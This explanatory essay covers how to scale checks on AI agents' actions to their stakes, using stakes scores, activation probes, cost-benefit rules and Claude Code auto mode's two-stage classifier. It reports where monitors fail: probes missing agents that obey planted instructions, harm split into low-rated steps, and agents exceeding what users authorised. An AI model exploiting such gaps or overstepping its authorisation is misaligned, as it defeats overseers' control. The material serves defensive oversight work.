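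But the operator couldn't have known that on 21 October, and attacks may have failed because so many others hurried. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) judged that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted". The low count could reflect either an overreaction or a successful defense, and Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) was still asking which in December. Some break-ins may also have come later or gone unreported. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) was describing the flaws as "widely exploited", which is hard to reconcile with the October account unless much changed in between.

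The October release left some flaws unfixed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that one of seven newly patched flaws came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Another flaw became public two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), and its fix took nearly four weeks.

The case for speed was much stronger for PHP than for CrowdStrike. A bad fix and a late fix could both have done great harm, and a team needs a separate method for weighing the two. Even so, an operator could act quickly and still keep some checks. Someone with 100 servers could update one, watch it for half an hour and then update the rest. The other 99 would stay exposed for 30 minutes longer, but a fix that broke the website would break it on only one server.

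### TLS early data: a quick route with an entry rule

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption standard that protects the connection between a browser and a website, has a quick route that accepts requests based on the harm they could do. Version 1.3, published in 2018, lets a returning browser send its first request sooner, as *early data*.

Normally, the browser and the server exchange opening messages before the browser sends a request. Both messages contain fresh random values, which the two sides use to work out the encryption keys for that connection. This exchange takes one round trip, which might last 100 milliseconds over a long distance. A browser that has visited before can skip the wait if it has stored a secret value from the previous connection. It encrypts its request with a key based on that value and sends the request along with its opening message.

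Early data has weaker protection against *replay*. Its key contains nothing fresh from the server, so the server can't always tell a new message from a copy of an old one. An attacker who records the message can't read it but can send it again. This is harmless if the message requests a news article, but if it requests a $100 payment, the server may pay twice. A server can keep a list of recent messages and reject repeats, but a service with many data centers has trouble keeping one list for all of them, and TLS 1.3 doesn't guarantee that copies will fail.

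To deal with this, the designers restricted what can be sent as early data. TLS 1.3 forbids early data for any kind of traffic until the rules for that traffic specify which messages are safe to send early. For web requests, a companion standard, RFC 8470 (2018), sets those rules. Unless a browser knows more about a particular request, it may send early only the types meant to change nothing on the server, mainly GET, which fetches a page. The browser must not send a POST request early, because websites use POST for things like placing orders.

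These labels can be wrong. A badly built website might cancel an order whenever a browser fetches a certain address, even though the browser treats the request as an ordinary GET. The standard lets the server decide what to do, because its operator can know what each address does. The server can hold the request until the greetings are complete, or refuse it with the status code 425, "Too Early". The browser then repeats the request over the fully established connection. A needless refusal delays the user by a fraction of a second, so the server can refuse whenever it is unclear whether a request is safe.

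The standard also covers the many websites where one machine receives requests and passes them to another. If the first machine forwards a request before it has ruled out a replay, it adds a marker showing that the request arrived early, and the second machine can still refuse it. The invented shop had no such arrangement when its support agent passed customers to the delivery agent.

A team that holds only an AI agent's riskier actions until a check finishes could have the systems that receive those actions refuse them, as the server can. For example, the payment system could reject any refund that arrived before the check had finished, however the agent had labeled it.

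The team couldn't copy the division between GET and POST unchanged, because it guards only against repetition, the danger that early data leaves open. An agent can look up a customer's address many times without changing anything, but showing that address to a stranger even once does harm. On a route that lacks a check for leaked personal data, lookups are among the actions that should wait.

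## Rating how much an action could harm

The TLS rule needs only two categories because it guards against one danger. An AI agent can do harm in several ways, so its actions need a finer rating. The rating should depend mainly on how badly a mistake could hurt whoever is worst affected, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it, and whether its effects would leave the organization's own systems.

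### Scoring one action

A team can turn these into a score from 1 to 4:

1. Write down the action together with its target, such as "delete the test database" instead of "delete". Assume that the action goes through and is a mistake.
2. Score the *severity* for whoever would suffer most. A nuisance gets 1, a real loss of money, time or privacy gets 2, and a loss that a person or company might never recover from gets 3.
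3. Add 1 for *reach* if the mistake would affect many people.
4. Subtract 1 if someone could fully undo the action before it did harm. Skip this step if the effects leave the organization's own systems.

$$\text{stakes} = \max(1,\ \text{severity} + \text{reach} - \text{undo})$$

The point values are only a convention, and a team should adjust them until they give sensible results for actions it already understands. The score excludes harm from delay, which the team counts separately.

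Severity and reach are easy to confuse. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, illustrates the difference with leaked passwords. Sending the passwords to a thousand people instead of one increases the leak's reach but not the severity of its content.

The test for whether an action can be undone has to be strict. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent's side must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The paper's experiments suggest a fourth condition, because restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased edits a colleague had made since.

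Here are the scores for six actions at the invented shop:

| Action | Severity | Reach | Undo | Leaves own systems? | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a product manual | 1 | 0 | 0 (nothing changes) | No | **1** |
| Editing a tracked file of website code before it goes live | 2 | 0 | 1 | No | **1** |
| Emailing one customer | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | **2** |
| Refunding $100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | **2** |
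| Changing a supplier's bank details | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not until the next payment | **3** |
| Deleting the live customer database, with no tested backup | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | **4** |

The email gets a 2 because an agent that writes freely could include another customer's address, even though most emails are harmless. If the agent could only fill in the delivery date on a fixed template, the worst mistake would be a wrong date, and the score would drop to 1.

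An employee can change the bank details back in a minute, but if the next payment goes out first, the money reaches a thief. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes restoring the data from reversing the real-world consequences, and here only restoring the data is easy. If the shop held payments to a changed account until the supplier confirmed the change, the team could subtract a point.

A tested backup would likewise lower the database deletion's rating from 4 to 3. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent's instructions change halfway through a task, a better model can't make the agent's earlier actions easier to undo, but better tools can, for instance by leaving the irreversible steps until last.

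### The same command with a different target

A team needs to score each tool call separately, because the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into four risk tiers, gives the example of a bulk delete with and without a filter. Without the filter, the same tool deletes everything.

Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by giving each tool the rating for its broadest possible effect. A rule can then lower the rating for a narrow use that someone has positively identified as safer. The absence of an obviously dangerous word isn't enough to lower it, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it. Any tool the software doesn't recognize gets the top rating.

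Actions that only read data can also do harm. When Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for installing bug fixes on live web applications.

Whom an action affects can matter as much as what it targets. Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that an agent's legal obligations depend on its field, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights that action affects. A customer-service agent that emails a buyer mainly has to meet transparency and data-protection rules. A recruitment agent may use the same tool to reject an applicant, but the EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk.

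Tool makers often label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from their own ratings. For 20 tools, someone relying on the labels would have skipped an approval that the researchers' ratings required. The researchers' ratings are drafts and may also be wrong, but a gap this large is a good reason to check a label before trusting it.

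### When raters disagree

Ratings also depend on who makes them. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, agreed with 75, raised 67 and lowered 6. These figures don't measure how often two independent experts would agree, because an AI system helped draft the ratings and Sufi approved most of the new ones in batches after an AI system proposed them. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change, and others were about who could restore the earlier state or whether a possible failure should count.

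A team can settle such questions in writing before it rates anything. For example, it might decide that an automatic notice to a colleague doesn't count as leaving the organization's systems. If two careful raters still disagree, the higher score is safer for the moment, though a team that always takes the higher score will check too much.

Raters can agree on how severe an action is and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three language models rate the severity of agents' actions under attack. The models agreed closely with one another and with a rule-based rating, but all three missed cases in which an agent took a series of steps, each worse than the last.

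### When small actions add up

People can miss such a series too if they score one action at a time, just as a cap on each refund doesn't stop a thousand small wrong ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on accumulated actions as one of two main unsolved problems.

A running total helps a lot when the possible harm is lost money. The shop could score each refund by the total the agent has paid out in the past hour, so that a $100 refund that brings the total to $5,000 gets the same score as a single $5,000 payment. An agent could still stay just under the threshold every hour, so the shop would want a daily total as well.

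Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. Reading a customer's file and emailing a short note each get a low score, but together they can leak the file. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none could alone.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for such combinations. Once an agent has read any data, the software gives the top rating to every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of agents at work. In all 29 recordings where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could tell which action was responsible, the rule would have held that action for approval. A simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have held it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine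 more than the simpler one. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

### How rare irreversible actions are

Heavy checks are practical if few actions need them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how many do, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call with its context and judged whether it was irreversible, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved.

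Claude judged that only 0.8 percent of the calls took irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls.

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the sampled calls, so they tested Claude's judgments on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests and may not have seen some safeguards. It rated each call alone, so it would have missed harm that came from a series of individually harmless steps.

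The sample also leans toward software engineering, which made up nearly half the calls. A single software task can involve hundreds of small edits, so the 0.8 percent average may be far too low for a particular agent. For example, a support agent that looks up eight things, pays a refund and sends an email has taken two irreversible actions out of ten.

The difference matters a great deal for cost. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 calls a day and an employee needs two minutes to review one:

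| Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent | 80 | 2.7 |
| 20 percent | 2,000 | 67 |
| All | 10,000 | 333 |

If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, one person could review them all in a morning. If Claude had missed half of them, the true share would be 1.6 percent, and one person could still review them all in a day. At 20 percent, the shop would need eight or nine full-time reviewers, so it would have to be more selective about which actions to review.

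Automatic checks leave more room. If a second model took five seconds to check each irreversible action, the average delay at 0.8 percent would be:

$$0.008 \times 5 \text{ s} = 0.04 \text{ s per call}$$

The average wait is well below even a 200-millisecond budget, but the few customers whose actions the model checks would each wait the full five seconds.

Not all irreversible actions are high-stakes. Most emails to customers, for example, would do little damage if they were wrong. A team that reviews only actions with a score of 3 or 4 should therefore have fewer to review than one that reviews every irreversible action. To find out how many it would have, the team needs its own count, which it can get by scoring the actions in a week of logs.

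### Published rating schemes

Several groups published rating schemes in 2026, and the schemes differ first in what they rate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates whole agents, scoring each from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, reach, the sensitivity of its data and how long it remembers things. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on the other eleven dimensions can't offset one serious danger.

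That protects against overlooking a danger, but it also puts many agents in the top tier. An agent that only reports where parcels are would be high-risk if it remembered customers from one month to the next, because long-term memory gets a 3. The framework also uses an average score to separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average never changes the result. Any score of 2 makes an agent at least medium-risk, and if no score is above 1, the average is 1.

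Rating whole agents can help a company decide which ones need a thorough review before launch. But the shop can't use that rating to decide which of an agent's actions to hold, because the refund and the parcel lookup get the same tier.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse, and labels notifying a customer "hard to reverse". Judging by actions alone, it rates an agent that only reads data as safer than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click, even if the read-only agent works entirely on its own. Liu and colleagues would put the read-only agent in the top tier because of its independence. The action-based view seems better for setting oversight tiers, since an agent's independence reflects how much oversight it has now but is a poor guide to how much it needs.

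Under Singapore's broader government guidance on agents, organizations should set points at which a person must approve an action. The guidance lists four triggers: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behavior and limits the user has set. The first two match the score above. Unlike a fixed table, the third can catch an action that someone has rated too low.

### Is detection useless against irreversible harm?

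Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, go further than these schemes. The authors, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, argue that monitoring can't protect anyone against irreversible harm that is too large to bear. They begin with a formula modeled on the one banks use for bad loans:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{reach}$$

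They argue that a firm can bear losses only up to some limit, and that some irreversible actions could do more harm than that. Detection comes too late to stop such an action, so no amount of detection brings the worst case within the limit. The firm therefore has to rely on prevention, which makes the action less likely.

Suppose a loss of $1 million would bankrupt the shop, and losing its customer records would cost $5 million. A monitor that detects the deletion only after it happens wouldn't save the shop, however quickly it detects it.

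Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and their conclusion follows almost at once. But the assumption is false for many agents, because a blocking check can stop a deletion before it happens. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, relies on such a check when it calls for human approval of irreversible actions on outside systems. Nagaraj and Lee's result is therefore a strong argument against relying on parallel and after-the-fact checks for such actions, but not against checking them in advance.

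Even a blocking check may not be enough for the largest harms. Suppose the shop's agent would wrongly try to delete the customer records ten times a year. A blocking check with a recall of 90 percent would stop nine attempts and let one through, which would ruin the company. Taking away the agent's permission to delete the records would stop all ten. An employee with that permission could still make the same mistake, so the shop needs the backup as well.

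A late check can still help when harms come in a series, because it can stop the remaining ones. Nagaraj and Lee, though, are mainly concerned with a single fault that hits many firms at once because their agents all use the same model. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so they give no estimate of how likely this is.

### Spotting high stakes while the system runs

For most agent actions, software can quickly find the score by looking up the tool and its target in a table. Conversations are harder to score because the stakes depend on what the words mean, as when a chatbot answers a question about medication doses without calling any dangerous tool.

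A *probe* is a small classifier that can estimate this from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model turns text into and passes through its layers. The model has already computed these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on conversations generated by another model and tested them on six other sets of text, including medical notes and messages about mental health. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes example at random, the best probes gave the high-stakes one the higher score more than 91 percent of the time. They performed about as well as a medium-sized language model while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

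A monitor that ranks examples well can still miss many high-stakes cases when few false alarms are allowed. With the false-positive rate held to 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55 percent. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". A request for help harassing people also scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

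Real use is probably harder than the test, because a deployed probe also has to score ambiguous cases. The researchers had a language model label the examples and discarded those it found ambiguous, because "high-stakes" is a fuzzy idea that people also disagree about.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reexamined probes on the same benchmark. A probe combined with a word-based classifier ranked examples correctly almost 96 percent of the time. With the alarm set to keep false positives under 5 percent, it caught 64 percent of high-stakes inputs and in practice wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the others. If 80 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests were high-stakes, this monitor would catch about 51 of them, miss 29 and flag about 65 harmless ones. The extra work would be small, but the shop couldn't rely on the monitor to catch every high-stakes request.

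False alarms also build up over a long task. If each step has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in ten steps is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Performance can also drop sharply in new settings. One probe Gao tested was meant to predict whether an agent would obey an attacker's planted instructions. It ranked runs correctly 92 percent of the time, but at the 5 percent setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

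Given these miss rates, a probe should be able to raise an action's rating but never lower it, so that any case it misses keeps its rating from the table. The probe can also pass what it flags to a slower model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which this pairing reached most of the slower model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe uses alone.

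A busy system can lose even this protection. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, puts monitoring probes outside the path that produces the answer. If a probe falls behind, it skips data to avoid making the user wait, unless the operator chooses otherwise. *Undercurrent* also supports probes that run in the main path and can stop a request before the model produces the next word. An auditor should find out which kind a company uses.

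OpenAI has used the stakes of a conversation to justify a longer wait. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The delay may harm someone in distress, so a company that does this needs to know how much longer the slower model takes.

### Other ways to sort actions

The simplest alternative to setting oversight by stakes is to give every action the same check. Nobody has to rate actions, so nobody can rate them wrongly, and an attacker can't get a lighter check by disguising a dangerous action as a minor one. Rules for stock trading require certain checks on every order partly for this reason. This approach works well when the check takes little time and effort. With a more demanding check, it would take 333 hours of reviewing a day, most of it spent on parcel lookups,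 as the cost table above shows. A sensible compromise is to run the quick, easy checks on every action and add the more demanding ones where the stakes are high.

Another option is to check whatever the system is unsure about. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should sometimes decline to act when they are uncertain, partly because an early irreversible step limits what anyone can correct later. Agents seem to detect some of their own uncertainty. Anthropic found that its coding agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

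But uncertainty measures only how likely a mistake is. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of giving a wrong delivery date, which would cost the shop $5 in goodwill, and a 1 percent chance of entering the wrong bank details, which would cost $50,000:

$$0.30 \times \$5 = \$1.50 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times \$50{,}000 = \$500$$

Sorting actions by the agent's uncertainty would send the delivery date for review and let the bank details through. An agent that an attacker has deceived may also have very low uncertainty. Uncertainty, like a probe, is therefore useful for deciding when to add a check but not a good basis for removing one.

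The last alternative is to go by track record, giving lighter checks to an agent that has worked well for long enough. Many users already do this informally. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention.

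For rare disasters, a good record proves surprisingly little. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's failure rate is below $p$, a team needs $n$ independent actions without a failure, where:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

Gao uses the same formula to calculate how many harmless cases a team needs before it can set an alarm threshold. A failure rate below 5 percent requires 59 cases, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If the shop's agent changes a supplier's bank details twice a week, building that record would take almost 300 years, and switching to a new model would restart the count. The same agent might answer 1,000 questions about parcels a day and reach 30,000 in a month. A track record is therefore most informative about frequent, minor actions.

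## Working out which check each action should get

A stakes score ranks actions by the harm they could do, but it doesn't show whether a particular check is worth the wait. To decide that, a team has to measure the harm a heavier check would prevent and all the check's drawbacks in the same unit, usually money.

A heavier check prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the lighter check would have missed it. Its benefit is therefore the chance that the action is harmful, times the loss if it is, times the extra recall. On the other side, every action has to wait longer, whether or not it is harmful. The heavier check may also wrongly stop more harmless actions, and it costs something to run. The team should use the heavier check when:

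$$p \cdot L \cdot \Delta r \;>\; c \cdot \Delta t + (1-p) \cdot \Delta f \cdot F + k$$

Δ means the heavier check's figure minus the lighter check's. The table defines each term and gives invented values for two kinds of action at the online shop.

| Term | Meaning | Live refund | Overnight job |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is harmful | 1% | 1% |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful action goes through | $200 | $2 |
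| Δ*r* | Extra recall | 40 points (from 50% to 90%) | 40 points |
| *c* | Cost of delay per second | $0.01 | $0 |
| Δ*t* | Extra seconds | 5 | 5 |
| Δ*f* | Extra false-positive rate | 1 point | 1 point |
| *F* | Cost of a wrongful stop | $5 | $0.50 |
| *k* | Extra running cost per action | $0.02 | $0.02 |

The rule assumes that a check which catches a harmful action prevents the whole loss. If the verdict arrives after a bank transfer has become final, the extra recall for that transfer is zero, however good the check is at spotting fraud. Some heavier checks stop fewer harmless actions than the lighter ones do, which makes Δ*f* negative and turns the second cost into a benefit.

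### Refunds and overnight jobs

Suppose the shop pays 1,000 live refunds and runs 1,000 overnight jobs a day, and 1 percent of each are wrong. Unchecked, the ten wrong refunds would cost $2,000 and the ten wrong jobs $20. The lighter check catches half the errors of each kind, leaving losses of $1,000 on refunds and $10 on jobs. The heavier check catches 90 percent, leaving $200 and $2. Switching from the lighter check to the heavier one saves $800 a day on refunds and $8 on jobs.

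Holding 1,000 refunds for five more seconds each, at a cent a second, costs $50. The overnight jobs can wait for nothing. To find the delay cost at which the heavier check on refunds would stop paying for itself, the shop divides the saving by the total extra seconds:

$$\frac{\$800}{1{,}000 \times 5 \text{ s}} = \$0.16 \text{ per second}$$

At the break-even point, the five-second delay costs 80 cents per refund, or $576 an hour, which is far more than most customers' time is worth. The shop is more likely to lose money because customers give up and go elsewhere. If losing a customer costs the shop $80, the delay would have to drive away one extra customer in 100 to reach break-even. That seems unlikely in a typed chat, since Tan and colleagues' participants rated slower answers slightly higher, but it could happen on a voice call. The cost may also jump at some point instead of rising evenly,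 for example when a phone line is quiet for so long that callers hang up.

Wrongful stops and running costs don't change the result for refunds. The heavier check wrongly stops about ten more harmless refunds a day, which costs $49.50, and running it costs $20. Including the cost of delay, the heavier check costs $119.50 a day and saves $800. The break-even delay cost falls only from 16 cents a second to just under 15.

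The costs of wrongful stops and of running the check do change the result for the overnight jobs. Wrongful stops cost $4.95 and running the check costs $20, so the shop would spend about $25 to save $8. The check isn't worth buying even though the jobs can wait all night and the delay is free. The shop had given its heavy check to the wrong one of the two kinds of action. The number of actions doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies both sides of the rule.

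The cost of running a monitor can rise quickly during a long task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that read each message once with monitors that reread everything so far at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps of equal length, the first kind reads 100 steps' worth of text and the second reads 5,050. Caching, which lets a model reuse work on text it has already read, makes rereading cheaper.

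### When delay should win

Suppose the shop also has a security agent. It detects what looks like someone copying customer records through a delivery partner's account, and it can cut the account off. One such alarm in ten is a mistake, and a mistaken cut-off stops deliveries for half an hour and costs $500. A real attack costs $100 for every second it continues. The heavier check again adds five seconds and 40 points of recall.

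$$\text{benefit} = 0.1 \times \$500 \times 0.4 = \$20$$

$$\text{cost of delay} = 0.9 \times \$100 \times 5 = \$450$$

The agent should cut the account off after the lighter check. A heavier check would be worth it only if it took less than about a fifth of a second. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does the greater harm.

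But an attack in progress doesn't always justify the lighter check. If the account belonged to the company that handles all the shop's card payments, cutting it off by mistake might cost $100,000. The heavier check would be worth $4,000, so the shop should accept five more seconds of the attack to run it.

The shop may be able to avoid the choice by cutting the account off immediately, running the heavier check meanwhile, and restoring access if the alarm was false. A mistaken cut-off of the delivery partner would then last five seconds instead of half an hour, and would cost about $1.40 if the loss grows evenly with time. This works because the shop can reverse a cut-off, which it couldn't do with a final bank transfer.

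### When the chance and the loss are guesses

A team rarely knows *p* or *L* well, but it can work out how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. The heavier check costs about 12 cents per refund and adds 40 points of recall, so it is worth using as long as *p* times *L* is more than about 30 cents. The shop's estimate is $2. If only one of its two estimates were wrong, the heavier check would still be the better choice with an error rate as low as 0.15 percent or an average loss as low as $30. If the shop had overestimated both by a factor of three, though, the product would be 22 cents, and the lighter check would be better.

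A clean record doesn't show that *p* is zero. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that the upper bound on the risk for software that reads invoices and bank statements stays above zero after any number of documents without an observed error.

For changes to suppliers' bank details, the heavier check might be a phone call to the supplier, which costs $5 in employee time and again raises recall from 50 to 90 percent. The shop doesn't know whether one change in 100 or one in 10,000 is fraudulent, or whether a fraud would cost $5,000 or $500,000. The table shows how much an average call would save in each case.

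| Chance of fraud | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $50,000 | Loss of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $20 | $200 |
| 1 in 100 | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |

The call is worth more than $5 in six of the nine cases. If the shop thinks all nine are equally likely, the average saving is $274, and about four-fifths of that comes from the bottom right corner. The shop therefore doesn't need precise estimates, but it needs to check whether that corner is believable. A needless call wastes $5 at most, while skipping a needed one could lose far more, so the shop should call when it is unsure. If one loss would bankrupt the shop, the average is a poor guide, and the shop should also reduce the possible loss, for instance by capping payments to a newly changed account.

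A team that can't agree on dollar values can infer the relative costs from its existing settings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers chose alarm thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests by giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, partly because attacks are very rare. These weights apply to error rates, so they correspond to (1 − *p*) times *F* and *p* times *L* in the rule. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a missed attack costs about 10,000 times as much as a wrongful stop, even though false alarms have the larger weight.

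The rule has another weakness when the heavier check is a person, because it treats each action separately even though every review uses up some of that person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that past some point, sending a reviewer more actions can make the outcome worse.

### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

A two-stage check keeps the average delay low while giving suspicious actions a careful look. Anthropic built one into Claude Code, its coding agent, and published the design and test results in March 2026. In *auto mode*, an AI classifier takes over the approvals that users would otherwise have to click through. Anthropic sorted the agent's actions into three tiers:

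| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, planning, and whatever the user's own rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the user's project | None |
| 3 | Everything else, including system commands, web requests, outside tools, starting other agents, and changing files elsewhere | Both stages of the classifier, if needed |

Users can write rules that add actions to the first tier. But auto mode suspends any rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would exempt the most damaging commands from the check.

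Third-tier actions go to the classifier's fast first stage, and the second stage reasons step by step about any that the first stage flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

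When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks the user to step in. If a block was a mistake, the agent usually has to retry only once, so *F* stays small.

The table sets Anthropic's two tests on real actions beside a third, on artificial ones:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
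|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged. It also released about 11 percent of the dangerous ones in the 52-case test:

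$$\underset{\text{first stage}}{0.934} \times \underset{\text{second stage}}{0.89} \approx \underset{\text{overall recall}}{0.83}$$

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted something the user said as authorizing more than it did. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

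### Whether the trade is a good one

The decision rule can also show when the second stage is worth having. It lowers the false-positive rate by 8.1 points and recall by 10.4 points. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and leaving aside time and running costs, the second stage pays when:

$$0.999 \times 0.081 \times F > 0.001 \times 0.104 \times L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L < 780\,F \text{ (approximately)}$$

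If a wrongful stop costs 50 cents of a developer's time, the second stage is worth using for mistakes that cost less than about $390. It makes sense for a command that might ruin an afternoon's work, but not for one that might wipe a live database. Anthropic cautions that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

That limit depends on a very small sample. The 17 percent miss rate corresponds to 9 cases out of 52. A standard way to find the range of true rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval, where *m* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

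$$\frac{m + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 9 cases in 52, the true miss rate might be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent, which is about half to nearly double the published figure. If the second stage lowers recall by only 5 points, the limit on *L* rises from 780 to about 1,600 times *F*.

The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and they may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

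The gain in time is easier to estimate. Anthropic's article doesn't give times for the two stages, so suppose the first takes half a second and the second takes eight. If the first stage flags 8.5 percent of the actions it sees, the mean delay is:

$$0.5 + 0.085 \times 8 = 1.18 \text{ s}$$

Reasoning about every action would add eight seconds to each, or more than 13 minutes over 100 checked actions. The two-stage check adds about two minutes over the same 100, with most actions waiting half a second and a few waiting 8.5 seconds.

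*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a condition for adding a cheap first stage in front of an expensive one. The share of cases the first stage settles has to exceed its cost divided by the second stage's cost. The same condition works for time. Here the first stage needs to settle only 0.5/8, or about 6 percent, of cases to save time, and it settles 91.5 percent. A team should keep measuring that share, because a first stage that gradually flags more cases can end up adding delay.

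The benefit of a second stage depends on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which adding a second stage raises the share of flagged items that are real problems from 14 to 57 percent, but it regards two prompts to the same model as just one detector with extra latency. Anthropic's two stages use the same model and differ only in their final instruction, yet the second corrected most of the first one's false alarms. Asking the model to reason before answering seems to have been enough of a difference, at least for harmless actions.

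### Do the tiers follow stakes or latency?

Anthropic's tiers mostly follow stakes. Actions that change nothing skip the classifier, and so do edits that the user can reverse. The classifier checks every other action, which is the safe default for an unfamiliar tool. Latency was also a reason for the second tier, because Anthropic wanted to avoid delaying routine edits.

The decision rule supports skipping the classifier for an ordinary edit. Suppose one edit in 1,000 is harmful and undoing it costs $5. A classifier with 83 percent recall would save less than half a cent per edit, while a developer whose time is worth two cents a second would lose more than two cents waiting 1.18 seconds for it. But if the edit is to a file that controls who can log in, and a mistake would cost $5,000, the check would save about $4. The second tier treats both edits alike because both files are in the project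 folder.

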